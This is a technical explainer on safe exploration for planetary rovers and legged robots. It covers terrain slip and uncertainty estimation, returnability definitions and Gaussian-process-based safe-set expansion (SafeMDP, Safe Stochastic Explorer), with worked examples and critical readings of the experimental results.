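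Slip also depends on the vehicle's speed and load. In the simulations of *SlipNet* (2024), slip reached 0.4 at low and moderate wheel speeds but became high and unpredictable at much higher speeds. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a legged rover with an 80-kilogram payload got stuck in medium-strength soil. With 40 kilograms, it crossed that soil and got stuck only in the weakest. A slip map is therefore valid only for a particular vehicle, speed and load.

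### When a prediction lacks data

A learned model can give a precise prediction for ground unlike anything in its training data, so engineers need a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The intervals from a Gaussian process (GP) already provide one, but doubling the number of measurements increases the computation for an exact GP about eightfold.

Another option is an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained networks. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026) uses one to predict traction, the share of the commanded speed that the robot achieves. Each network predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances usually measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the means measures epistemic uncertainty. The training data probably cover the ground if three networks predict traction of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, but probably not if they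 predict 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The computer must run every network, and networks trained on the same data can still make the same mistake.

*Evidential networks* estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023), in *EVORA*, used this approach for off-road robots. It's no longer the newest system, but its steps are clear:

1. A person drives the robot for a few minutes while it records its traction, the height of the ground and the type of terrain.
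2. A network learns to predict a probability for each of several levels of traction. It can predict two likely outcomes for the same bush, which may bend under the robot or stop it.
3. A second network estimates how well the training data cover similar ground, and the software converts the result into an amount of "evidence".
4. The software combines the prediction with a prior, which is what it assumes without data. EVORA's prior treats every level of traction as equally likely.

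The last step uses a weighted average:

final probability = (prior evidence × prior probability + new evidence × predicted probability) / (prior evidence + new evidence)

Suppose there are ten levels of traction, and the prior gives each a probability of 10% and has a total evidence of 10. The network predicts an 80% chance of the best level. On familiar ground, where the network's evidence is 990, the final probability of the best level is (10 × 0.1 + 990 × 0.8) / 1,000, or about 79%. On unfamiliar ground, where the evidence is 2, it is about 22%.

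EVORA handles the two uncertainties differently. For varied but familiar ground, the planner uses the CVaR of traction, treating low traction as the bad outcome. For unfamiliar ground, it adds a penalty. In a simulated forest, avoiding unfamiliar ground raised the success rate by up to 30% but made trips longer. In an outdoor test of only six trips, with vegetation much taller than in its training data, a legged robot needed human help when it ignored unfamiliarity but not when it accounted for it.

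Always avoiding unfamiliar ground can be too cautious. *PIETRA* (Cai, Queeney and colleagues, 2024), EVORA's direct successor, replaced the "anything is possible" prior with simple physics, such as less traction on steeper dirt. In simulation, its prediction error on unfamiliar ground was 2.78, compared with 3.35 for EVORA and 3.10 for the physics model alone. In 20 runs each with a small car, PIETRA failed once, EVORA three times and the physics model four times. That is too few runs to rank the methods reliably, though PIETRA did best in both tests. On another planet, the physics prior could be dangerous, because a rule based on slope would predict good traction on flat, loose sand.

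Work from 2026 still separates the two uncertainties. Zuo and colleagues cite a method by Endo, Taniai and Ishigami that does so for wheel slip in planetary rovers. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) uses an evidential network to predict foot slip and four other properties from camera images. Of the two uncertainties, only the epistemic goes into its map. The map can therefore help a robot avoid unfamiliar ground, but it doesn't show where slip on familiar ground varies widely from one crossing to the next.

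### A safety map made by walking

In *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments* (March 2026), Jiang, Qian and Liu tested in simulation whether a robot could navigate safely using only proprioceptive sensing, meaning what it felt through the joints and motors of its legs. They cite NASA's rover Spirit, which got stuck in weak ground that looked harmless, as a reason not to rely on vision alone.

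At each step, the robot measures the force on its leg and how deep its foot sinks. It uses these to calculate penetration resistance, and an existing model of walking on sand converts that into a slip ratio. A Gaussian process then predicts slip over a 10 by 10 metre area divided into cells 10 centimetres wide.

To build the safety map, the software takes the upper end of each confidence interval, which is the predicted slip plus 1.73 standard deviations. If the prediction is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the upper end is about 0.29. The limit is 0.5, which leaves a margin before the robot gets stuck. The software also assumes that slip changes by at most 2 per metre (the Lipschitz constant). A new cell counts as safe if:

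upper end at a safe cell + 2 × distance to the new cell ≤ 0.5

The safe set can grow by about 11 centimetres, or one cell, from a safe cell with an upper end of 0.29. The controller treats everything outside the safe set as an obstacle.

Next, the robot chooses a frontier cell, on the edge of the safe set, to walk to. It considers only cells it can reach through safe ground and gives each two scores. The first is 1 − e^(−0.1g), where g is the number of new cells that could become safe if slip at the frontier were at the lower end of its interval. The second is e^(−0.1d), where d is the distance in metres from the robot to the frontier plus the distance from there to the goal. The robot picks the cell with the highest product. A frontier with 5 possible new cells and a total distance of 8 metres has a product of 0.39 × 0.45 = 0.18. One with 10 cells and 12 metres has a product of 0.63 × 0.30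 = 0.19, so the robot picks it despite the longer route.

Jiang and colleagues compared four methods of choosing where to go, using the soil properties that Liu and colleagues had measured. They tested each method in three trials on smoothly varying ground and three on ground with abrupt changes.

| How the robot chose its route | Successes on smooth ground | Successes on abrupt ground |
|---|---|---|
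| Straight to the goal | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Towards the goal within the safe set, without trying to expand it | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Alternating between the goal and expansion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Product of the two scores | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The second method often stalled at the edge of the safe set. On smooth ground, the robot travelled an average of 14.5 metres in 112 seconds with the product method, and 31.9 metres in 209 seconds with the alternating method. In a separate test without a goal, the product method certified 67% of the truly safe area in 1,000 seconds, compared with 59% for the alternating method.

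These results support the method of choosing frontiers more than the safety of the map. With three successes in three trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also took the Lipschitz constant from the simulation's true slip values, which a robot on another planet wouldn't have. If the errors follow a bell curve, true slip exceeds a bound of 1.73 standard deviations in about 4% of cells. The one-in-100,000 limit in the earlier risk budget required a bound of 4.26 standard deviations. Jiang and colleagues expect that a real robot's measurement errors would mostly slow the growth of the safe set, but they have not tested this on hardware.

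### Hazards that the model leaves out

Every method described so far estimates a quantity that engineers chose in advance. NASA's Curiosity rover encountered something that was not on the usual list of hazards. About a year after it landed in 2012, its aluminium wheels began to get holes and tears faster than engineers had expected. Sharp rocks fixed in hard ground caused the damage. Loose rocks would have rolled or sunk under the load, but these pressed into the wheels' skin, which is only about three-quarters of a millimetre thick between the treads.

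Ground that damages wheels can pass every check of slope, rock height and slip. A better slip model would not have helped Curiosity, because its wheels gripped well while the rocks damaged them. The model's epistemic uncertainty might have been low, since it would have had plenty of data from firm ground. The damage also built up over many metres, so no single map cell would have looked dangerous. Curiosity's team responded by inspecting the wheels regularly, choosing gentler routes and later adding software that adjusts the speed of each wheel to reduce the forces on it. To include this hazard in a risk map, engineers would need to add a quantity such as expected wheel damage per metre and limit its total.

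### Flagging unfamiliar ground

Software can partly protect against missed hazards by flagging ground that looks unlike its training data. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar patch of artificial terrain, one version of EVORA's detector would rank them correctly about 83% of the time (a score of 0.834, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The rate of missed hazards is a separate figure that depends on where engineers set the alarm threshold.

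Even a much better detector could raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of unfamiliar patches and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 patches are unfamiliar, it catches 90, misses 10 and raises 495 false alarms. About 85% of its alarms are false, and each false alarm may make the robot stop or take a detour.

*Do You Know the Way?* (2025) reports high detection accuracy on 858 test images from four simulated environments, including a forest and a warehouse. The detector learned one environment and had to flag images from the others, which is much easier than noticing that one patch of sand is softer than the next. *VAD4Space* (2026) uses 477 images from Curiosity to test software that picks out unusual geology for scientists. Some of the geological differences appear mainly in near-infrared light, so a detector using only ordinary colour images would have missed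 them.

A detector that flags unfamiliar ground can raise false alarms on safe terrain and miss hazards that were in its training data. If it had been trained on the ground Curiosity crossed before anyone noticed the holes in the rover's wheels, it would have learned to treat the sharp rocks as normal.

### Power, computing and time

The methods that handle uncertainty best tend to need the most computing. The table shows the computing that four set-ups needed on their test robots or, for Jiang and colleagues, in simulation.

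| System | Computer | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| EVORA, small car | Intel Core i7 with an Nvidia RTX 2060 graphics processor | 20 plans per second |
| EVORA, legged robot | Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a compact graphics computer | 5 plans per second |
| ProTrav, wheeled robot | Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin | 1 map and 5 plans per second |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulated legged robot | Eight-core desktop processor | 0.06 seconds to process each footstep measurement |

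An AGX Orin can draw up to about 60 watts, while Curiosity's nuclear generator supplied about 110 watts for the whole rover at the start of the mission. Engineers can save power with smaller maps, fewer sampled surfaces or less frequent updates, but each makes hazards easier to miss.

Measuring by touch needs less computing but more time. The simulated robot that certified 67% of the safe ground in a 10-metre square took almost 17 minutes. A rover waiting on firm ground can usually take that long, but a robot that keeps moving at 1 metre per second with ProTrav's onboard settings travels a metre between updates of a map only 4.2 metres across.

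## Requiring a way back from every place visited

A hazard map can show that a cell is within every limit without showing whether the robot could leave it. Suppose a crater has a firm, level floor and walls of loose sand at 15 degrees. A rover that can descend these walls but can't climb them will reach the floor unharmed and be stuck there permanently. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) calls such places "safe islands".

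In an ergodic world, a robot can get from any state to any other, so there are no safe islands. Real terrain is rarely ergodic, so the robot needs *returnability*, which means that every state it visits must have a safe path back to the region it already knows to be safe.

### A definition based on the return trip

Moldovan and Abbeel apply the requirement to a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state. A policy for exploring is safe at level δ if, whenever someone recalls the robot, a return policy can bring it home with probability at least δ. In symbols, the exploration policy πₒ is δ-safe if there is a return policy πᵣ for which:

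E_β [ E_(s₀, πₒ) [ E_(S_T, πᵣ) [ B ] ] ] ≥ δ

B is 1 if the robot gets home and 0 if it doesn't. The innermost average covers chance events on the return trip, which starts from S_T, the robot's state at the recall time T. The next average covers chance events on the trip out from home, s₀. The outermost covers all the ways the world might be, weighted by β, the robot's current beliefs. If the robot assigns a 90% probability to worlds where the return works 99% of the time, and 10% to worlds where it never works, the result is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, so the policy is safe at a level of 0.85 but not 0.9.

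The recall time is random. In the Mars experiment described below, each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last, so a recall came after about 1,000 steps on average.

### Three simpler rules that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of policies, not states. Suppose each crossing of a sandy cell has a 2% chance of trapping the rover permanently. A plan that crosses once and comes back succeeds 96% of the time, while a plan that patrols across the sand forever is certain to fail eventually. Both plans use the same cell and the same move, so engineers who list the safe states and forbid the rest would have to allow both plans or forbid both.

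The definition requires a single return policy, evaluated across all the possible worlds. Requiring only that some way back exists in each world would be too weak. If a robot in a basin cannot tell which of two gullies leads home and which leads into a pit, a way home exists in either case, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Planning on the average model fails for a different reason. Suppose a ramp is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. The average model gives each attempt an independent 50% chance of success, so a planner using it calculates a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. But if the first attempt fails, so will the other nine. The average model treats epistemic uncertainty about the ramp as if it were new randomness on each attempt.

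### Why planners use an approximation

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the problem grows. Their proof turns a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a map. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "A or B or not C". On the map, the way home has a stage for each clause, and each stage has three gates, each of which opens only if the matching part of the clause is true. The robot can get home in at least one possible world only if the puzzle has a solution. Each world is one choice of true and false for all the variables, so 30 variables give about a billion worlds.

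The difficulty arises because distant gates can depend on the same variable. Engineers can't assume that no such links exist, because a robot needs them to learn about ground before entering it.

The practical algorithm replaces all the possible worlds with their average and subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. If a move either works or doesn't, and works with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 for an even chance but only about 0.02 when p is 99%. The algorithm then has two steps:

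1. It finds the best return policy. Reaching home earns 1 point, and every uncertain move costs its penalty. The resulting score for a state, v, is a lower limit on the chance of getting home from there.
2. It finds the policy that explores the most, provided that the average v at the time of recall, less the penalties on the way out, is at least δ.

Standard methods solve both steps efficiently. The robot moves once, updates its map and plans again.

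One of the paper's small grid worlds shows how far off the shortcut's estimate can be. The way back crosses an unseen square with five equally likely heights, one of which would block the robot, so the true chance of return is 80%. The plain average model gives 100% because it lets the robot keep trying, with a fresh 80% chance each time. The algorithm subtracts a penalty of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for each attempt, so its estimate v satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, which gives v = 0.6. It therefore puts the chance of failure at 40%, twice the true figure. This error is on the safe side, but a team that required a 70% chance of return would miss ground that the exact definition allows.

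The published algorithm resets "home" to the robot's current position each time it plans, so its safety guarantee covers a return to the last planning point, not to the landing site. If 50 successive plans each used their full 2% risk allowance, and the risks were independent, the chance of an unbroken way back to the start would be only 36%.

### A simulated rover on a real Martian map

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a HiRISE height map of a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars. They divided the area into 5,000 squares, each 20 metres wide, which is about how far they expected Curiosity to drive while waiting for new instructions. The simulated rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter places it couldn't leave.

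At the start, the rover's estimate of each square's height had an uncertainty of roughly 25 centimetres or more, depending on how rough the ground was. It could measure other squares from a distance, with a typical error of 2 centimetres at 20 metres and 10 centimetres at 100 metres. The researchers ran it for 15,000 steps at each safety level and measured exploration by the drop in entropy, or how much uncertainty the rover removed from the height map.

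| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Even under the strictest requirement in the table, a rover learned more than twice as much. A rover that had to be 98% safe according to the average model did as badly as the one with no requirement, so the third counterexample also matters on realistic terrain. No exploration was possible when the safety requirement was 100%.

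The experiment is better evidence for the idea than for any particular safety level. It covers one area, and the paper doesn't report how often rovers got stuck at each setting. The sensing model depends only on distance, so a ridge never hides the ground behind it. Planning is also slow. At 5.9 seconds per step, 15,000 steps take about a day of computing on the researchers' machine, and a rover's computer would probably be slower.

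### When the same command can have several results

The simulated Mars rover always reached the next square if the slope allowed it. SafeMDP, which Turchetta and colleagues built around checking that a robot can reach a state and return from it, also assumes that each command has one predictable result. A rover on sand may drift off its path or slide backwards, so it needs a safe response everywhere it might end up.

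To be sure of a way back, a robot must know all the possible results of a move before making it. Roderick and colleagues let their algorithm learn these results by practising on similar ground that is already safe. They have to assume that every possible result has at least some known minimum probability. If that minimum is 5%, 90 trials give a 99% chance of seeing any particular result at least once. If it is 0.1%, the robot needs about 4,600 trials for the same chance.

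They also require that the robot can return with probability 1, but this alone allows very long journeys. Suppose a rover at the foot of a sandy slope moves up one cell with each successful command and slides back one cell with each failure. If 75% of commands succeed, climbing 20 cells takes about 39 commands on average. At 50% it takes 400, and at 40% about 40,000. Roderick and colleagues exclude the worst cases by assuming that travel times within the safe set grow only moderately with the size of the problem. They describe the 50% case as exponential, but there the time grows with the square of the distance. It grows exponentially when sliding back is more likely than moving up. A better rule for a robot with a battery, which Moldovan and Abbeel mention as an option, is to require return within a fixed number of steps.

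### The return test in Safe Stochastic Explorer

Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, published in February, give a procedure for finding the cells from which a robot can return despite random motion. It starts with two sets: cells already certified as completely safe, and a larger set of cells that seem to be within the safety limit. The procedure then works as follows:

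1. Keep a cell from the larger set if some move has any chance of reaching a certified cell and no chance of leaving the larger set.
2. Treat the kept cells as destinations too, and look for more cells that can reach them. Repeat until there are no more to add.
3. Discard the cells that did not qualify, so that the larger set shrinks.
4. Run the test again on the smaller set, and stop when a full pass removes nothing.

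The check must be repeated because a cell can pass at first and still lead the robot to a dead end. In the illustration below, "home" is certified, and each of the four other cells is within the limit and has only one useful move.

| Cell | Where the move can lead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Home (70%) or back to A (30%) | Stays in the set |
| B | Home (70%) or C (30%) | Removed in the third pass, because C has gone |
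| C | B (90%) or D (10%) | Removed in the second pass, because D has gone |
| D | Only D | Removed in the first pass |

From B, the chance of ever ending in D is about 4%. A planner following Moldovan and Abbeel's definition with δ at 95% could accept that, but this test requires the chance to be zero. A further test lets the robot attempt a new cell only if every place where the move could end has passed the return test.

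The test considers only which outcomes are possible, so the percentages in the table don't affect the result. This helps when engineers don't know the exact odds. But leaving a possible outcome off the list can break the guarantee, and almost any move would fail under a bell curve, because it gives every distance some probability. The guarantee also depends on the map, since the robot uses a Gaussian process and a Lipschitz constant to judge the safety limit.

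Shinde and colleagues simulated a ground robot in eight environments with craters or similar hazards. The robot moved to the intended cell only 35% of the time and otherwise drifted to a diagonal cell on either side. Using their method, it reached the goal in all 80 trials and never broke the safety limit. An earlier method that assumes predictable motion, modified to check its next intended cell, succeeded in 35% of trials and broke the limit in the other 65%.

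Eighty trials without a violation still allow a true failure rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. The simulated drift was also gentler than real slip in that the robot always moved a full step in the intended direction, even when it drifted diagonally. It never spun its wheels in place or slid backwards.

The test is hard to apply when positions are not divided into cells, so the version for continuous space drops the return requirement and checks only that the robot is likely to arrive somewhere safe. Over 425 runs, it reached the goal 70% of the time and broke the limit 7% of the time, compared with 42% and 50% for the earlier method. It did neither in the other 23% of runs, and the researchers acknowledge that it can get stuck.

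They also tried a setting that gradually narrows the safety margin when the robot finds nowhere to go. Success rose to 88%, and violations rose to 10%. This is a poor trade for a robot that nobody can rescue, because operators can sometimes help a rover that has stopped but usually can't help one in a pit. In the hardware tests, a robotic arm pushed cans across a table, also without the return guarantee, so the full return test has only been tried in simulation.

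### When home is the wrong destination

Mars rovers do not return to Earth, but Opportunity's team still wanted a way out of each crater so that the rover could reach other targets. Being confined to a sunny crater floor would not have destroyed the rover, so the owners have to decide whether confinement counts as a loss. Near the end of a mission, if the best remaining rocks are inside a crater, they might reasonably give up the way out.

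Sometimes the nearest safe exit is ahead. Suppose an AUV with a range of 100 kilometres crosses beneath a 70-kilometre ice shelf. After 50 kilometres, it has only just enough range left to return to its starting point, so a strict return rule would forbid it to go further, even though open water is only 20 kilometres ahead. A sensible rule would require the AUV to stay within range of at least one edge, and would count the far edge only if the team has good evidence that it is open. Similarly, a drone whose only task is to deliver a map may need to return to radio range but not to its operator. Moving vehicles also need a fallback manoeuvre to survive the next few seconds, however good their route home is.

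A path home is also too weak a requirement for a solar-powered rover exploring the permanently dark craters near the Moon's south pole, because the rover may get home with an empty battery just as the sunlight disappears. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2023) replaces home with a set of *safe havens*, which can be any places that get some sunlight. Reaching a haven counts as safe only if the rover arrives with enough charge to survive there until a set time. For example, a rover that uses 40 watts while hibernating needs 2,000 watt-hours on top of its minimum reserve if the haven is about to go dark for 50 hours.

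The state therefore includes the time and battery charge as well as the map cell. In the simulation, crossing one 240-metre cell takes 40 minutes and about 147 watt-hours. The rover has a fault every kilometre on average, which gives a 21% chance of at least one fault per cell. Each fault uses up five hours and 400 watt-hours, and the delay may make the rover miss its chance to recharge.

The method assigns a risk of 0 to safe states and 1 to failed ones, then works backwards. For every other state, it finds the action that gives the lowest average risk over the states that could follow, and assigns that average to the state. The result is a recovery policy that gives the best action for every combination of place, time and charge. No plan has zero risk, because any number of faults could occur in a row.

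Computers can do this only by rounding time and charge, and ordinary rounding can make a state look safer than it is. Lamarre and colleagues always round the charge down. They can't do the same with time, because a later arrival may be better or worse depending on the shadows, so they calculate the risk for both the earlier and the later time and use the higher. In tests of 100 starting states, with a million simulated fault histories each, two ordinary rounding methods sometimes underestimated the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, but this method never did.

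A rover programmed only to survive would leave the shadowed region at once. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) therefore uses the recovery policy to constrain a plan for visiting scientific targets. The planner looks for a route through all the targets, in a fixed order, with at most a 2% chance of failing to reach a safe haven. If it finds none, it drops the last target and tries again. After a fault, it searches for a new route from the rover's current state, and if no route meets the limit, the rover retreats under the recovery policy.

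Both lunar studies assume a known, constant fault rate and orbital maps that show which cells the rover can cross. On unmapped ground, the rover would have to find out for itself which cells it can cross before it could rely on any route to a haven.

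## Expanding the region known to be safe

To explore, a robot has to enlarge its seed set without entering any cell that might be unsafe. SafeMDP, the 2016 algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, repeats a cycle in which it predicts how safe the nearby cells are, adds those that pass three tests, sends the robot to a safe cell where a measurement could help show that more cells are safe, and updates the prediction. Later methods keep most of this cycle and share many of its weaknesses.

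The only unknown in SafeMDP is a safety quantity, such as slope, which the robot can measure with some error in the cells it visits.

### Predicting the slope of an unmeasured cell

The prediction comes from a Gaussian process (GP). Its main ingredient is the *kernel*, k(s, s′), a formula for how closely the values at two cells s and s′ vary together. It is usually large for neighbouring cells and close to zero for distant ones. Given a list of readings y, the GP predicts a mean and a variance for any cell s:

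μ(s) = k(s)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(s)

Here k(s) lists the kernel values between s and each measured cell, K holds the kernel values among the measured cells, σₙ² is the variance of the sensor's error, and I is the identity matrix. The formulas assume an average of zero before any data arrive, so engineers can subtract a typical value from the readings and add it back to the predictions.

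With a single reading, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose slopes in the area are typically 15 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the kernel for two points d metres apart is 25 × e^(−d²/18). The robot measures a slope of 10 degrees in its own cell, 5 below the typical value.

- In the measured cell, the kernel is 25. The mean is 15 − 5 × 25/26 = 10.2 degrees and the variance is 25 − 25²/26 = 0.96, so the standard deviation is about 1 degree.
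- Three metres away, the kernel is 15.2. The mean is 12.1 degrees and the standard deviation is 4.
- Nine metres away, the kernel is only 0.3. The prediction is back to about 15 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, as if the robot had measured nothing.

The confidence interval is μ ± √β σ, and the engineers choose β. If β is 9, the interval extends three standard deviations either side of μ, from about 7 to 13 degrees in the measured cell. SafeMDP keeps only the part of each new interval that overlaps with the earlier ones for the same cell. This prevents the intervals from widening and the safe set from shrinking, but if an interval ever excludes the true value, every later interval for that cell will exclude it too.

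### Three tests for a new cell

A cell joins the safe set if it passes all of these tests:

1. **Safe.** For some cell already in the safe set, the upper end of the slope interval plus the Lipschitz constant times the distance to the new cell is within the limit.
2. **Reachable.** One move leads into the new cell from the safe set.
3. **Returnable.** A path leads from the new cell back to the previous safe set, using only cells that pass the first test.

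SafeMDP assumes that each command has one certain result, so a return path either exists or doesn't. Its test for a return path therefore doesn't have to use a return probability, as Moldovan and Abbeel's definition does, or check every possible outcome, as Safe Stochastic Explorer does.

The table shows how far ahead the ground can be certified as safe from different readings along a row of cells one metre apart. It uses the same figures as the crater example, a limit of 25 degrees and a change of at most 4 degrees per metre.

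| Slope interval in the robot's cell | Distance certified ahead | Distance if the slope is really at the lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ± 3 | 3 m, because 13 + 3 × 4 = 25 | 4 m, because 7 + 4 × 4 = 23 |
| 18 ± 3 | 1 m, because 21 + 4 = 25 | 2 m, because 15 + 2 × 4 = 23 |
| 22 ± 3 | None, because 25 + 4 = 29 | 1 m, because 19 + 4 = 23 |

After the first reading, three cells ahead pass the safety test, but the reachability test allows only one new cell to be added to the safe region per cycle. Adding all three takes three cycles, but the robot does not have to measure each cell before entering the next.

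The 22-degree reading doesn't certify any new cell, but repeating the measurement might. If further readings narrow the interval to 20 ± 1 degrees, the next cell passes, because its slope could be at most 21 + 4 = 25 degrees. If the readings keep averaging 22, the next cell can't be certified from here, because even a perfectly known slope of 22 degrees could rise to 26 within a metre. In that case, about ten readings with independent errors would narrow the interval to less than a degree either side of 22. Even the lower end would then be too steep to certify the next cell, so the robot could stop repeating the measurement.

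Now suppose a patch of loose sand lies one metre to the side of the second cell ahead. It is about 2.2 metres from the rover, so the 10 ± 3 reading limits its slope to 13 + 2.2 × 4 ≈ 22 degrees, and it passes the safety test. The rover can drive down into the sand from the second cell, so the patch becomes reachable once that cell is in the safe set. But the rover can't climb back up the sand, and the patch has no other exit, so it fails the third test and stays out of the safe set. It would pass if a firm, certified path led from it back to the row.

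### Where to measure next, and when to stop

SafeMDP calls a safe cell an *expander* if an optimistic reading there could certify at least one more cell as safe. The robot goes to the expander with the widest confidence interval, where a reading is most informative. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest path there inside the safe set. It then takes a reading, recalculates the GP and repeats the tests.

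Exploration ends when no expanders remain, or when the interval at every remaining expander is no wider than a chosen accuracy, ε. If ε is 2 degrees, the robot stops once each of those intervals spans at most 2 degrees of slope.

The rule ignores distance, so it can send the robot on long trips between measurements, as Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge. It also ignores any destination the robot may have. Goal-directed methods change this part of the cycle.

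### What the theorem promises

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a robot using SafeMDP never enters an unsafe cell during exploration. They also prove that, with the same probability, after a finite number of measurements the safe set contains every cell that any method could certify from that seed set with accuracy ε, and no cell that is unsafe or has no way back. The guarantee does not cover a safe plateau behind an impassable ridge, because the robot could never reach it safely.

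The proof needs all of these assumptions:

- The number of cells is finite, and each command has one known result.
- Every cell in the seed set is safe, and safe paths connect all of them.
- The sensor's errors average zero and stay within a known bound.
- The safety quantity obeys a known Lipschitz constant.
- The engineers know an upper bound, B, on how sharply the safety quantity varies relative to the chosen kernel. The formal measure is the squared norm in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), a set of functions built from that kernel.
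- The interval width follows the formula β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ), where t is the number of measurements and γ is the most information that t measurements could give about the safety quantity.

The last formula gives enormous intervals. After 100 measurements, with δ at 5% and γ at only 1, the second term alone is 300 × (ln 2,000)³, or about 132,000. Its square root is 363, so each interval would extend at least 363 standard deviations each way. In the worked example, even the interval for the cell that the robot had just measured would extend more than 350 degrees each way, so the robot would never leave its seed set.

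### The test on Martian terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation on a HiRISE height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. They used the map's full resolution of one metre, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel had used 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could move in four directions and was rated to climb 30 degrees. The researchers set the limit at 25 degrees, which allows a climb of 47 centimetres between neighbouring squares. Going down was always allowed, so SafeMDP had to judge each direction separately, which it can do by treating every move as an extra state with its own safety value.

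The rover started on fairly level ground, with a hill it could not climb on one side and a crater it could not leave on another. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe climb. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area, went round the crater and attempted no unsafe climb. The other methods each lacked something:

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Safety and return tests, but no preference for expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
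| Safety test without the return test | Soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety test | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The comparison shows that the safety and return tests prevent different failures, and that a safe robot can waste most of its time measuring in the wrong places. But the comparison covers only one area, and the researchers did not use the settings their theorem requires.

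### What the experiment's settings do to the guarantee

The researchers fixed β at 2. By the paper's formula, the interval then extends √2, or about 1.41, standard deviations each way. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the true value lies beyond the unsafe end about 8% of the time. The researchers also tuned the GP's settings, including the 14.5-metre distance over which heights vary together, to get both safety and good exploration. They judged each cell's safety by its own GP interval and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders, so safety in the experiment depended almost entirely on the tuned GP.

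With these choices, the theorem no longer guarantees safety. Turchetta and colleagues say they aimed for safety at each iteration separately because a guarantee over the whole run makes the robot very cautious. Without the theorem, the evidence for safety is one run of 525 iterations with no unsafe move. If the iterations were independent, that result would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as 0.57% per iteration. At that rate, a second run of the same length would have a 95% chance of at least one unsafe move. A rover at a new site would also have no earlier successes to use for tuning.

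*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) lists SafeMDP's fixed β among several shortcuts that invalidate such guarantees, though it treats the value as two full standard deviations. It tests the same shortcut on SafeOpt, the algorithm that SafeMDP extends. SafeOpt searches for a machine's best setting without trying unsafe ones, and it can jump between settings, whereas a rover has to drive. Even with the right kernel and a slightly cautious Lipschitz constant, SafeOpt with β fixed at 2 broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

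The test shows that an interval of two standard deviations can fail often even when the smoothness assumptions are right. Two standard deviations may be a reasonable bound for one cell, but SafeOpt relies on the bound holding at every setting it considers, over the whole run. The 29% shouldn't be read as a prediction for a rover, because all the runs used one artificial function and the limit was close to the function's average, so unsafe settings were never far away.

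Engineers can now avoid both the fixed guess and the very wide intervals of the 2016 formula. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, describe a newer formula whose intervals are only slightly wider than those from the usual guesses. SafeOpt stayed safe with it in their experiments. But the formula still needs an upper bound on the RKHS norm, and they argue that nobody can yet derive one from ordinary engineering knowledge. When they supplied a bound that was too low, SafeOpt broke the limit significantly often.

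### A cliff between smooth readings

Suppose a rover has measured slopes of 10 degrees in two cells two metres apart, reaching the second by a roundabout route. The GP from the worked example predicts 9.9 degrees for the cell in between, with an interval of about 7 to 12. The cell also passes the Lipschitz test, because its slope can be at most 13 + 4 = 17 degrees. But a ledge one metre high runs through the cell. The rover drives over the edge even though every reading was accurate and the cell passed the safety test by a clear margin.

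More readings on either side would make the prediction worse, because they would narrow the interval around the wrong answer. The variance formula uses the positions of the measurements but not their values, so even a surprising reading does not widen the intervals unless the engineers also revise the kernel.

A smaller error in the assumption can also lead the robot to certify unsafe ground. If the slope can change by 8 degrees per metre, the ground three metres from a reading of 10 ± 3 could be as steep as 37 degrees, yet a robot that assumes 4 degrees per metre would certify it. A very cautious constant, however, makes exploration nearly impossible. At 12 degrees per metre, the robot can certify only one metre from the same reading instead of three, and nothing from a reading of 18 ± 3.

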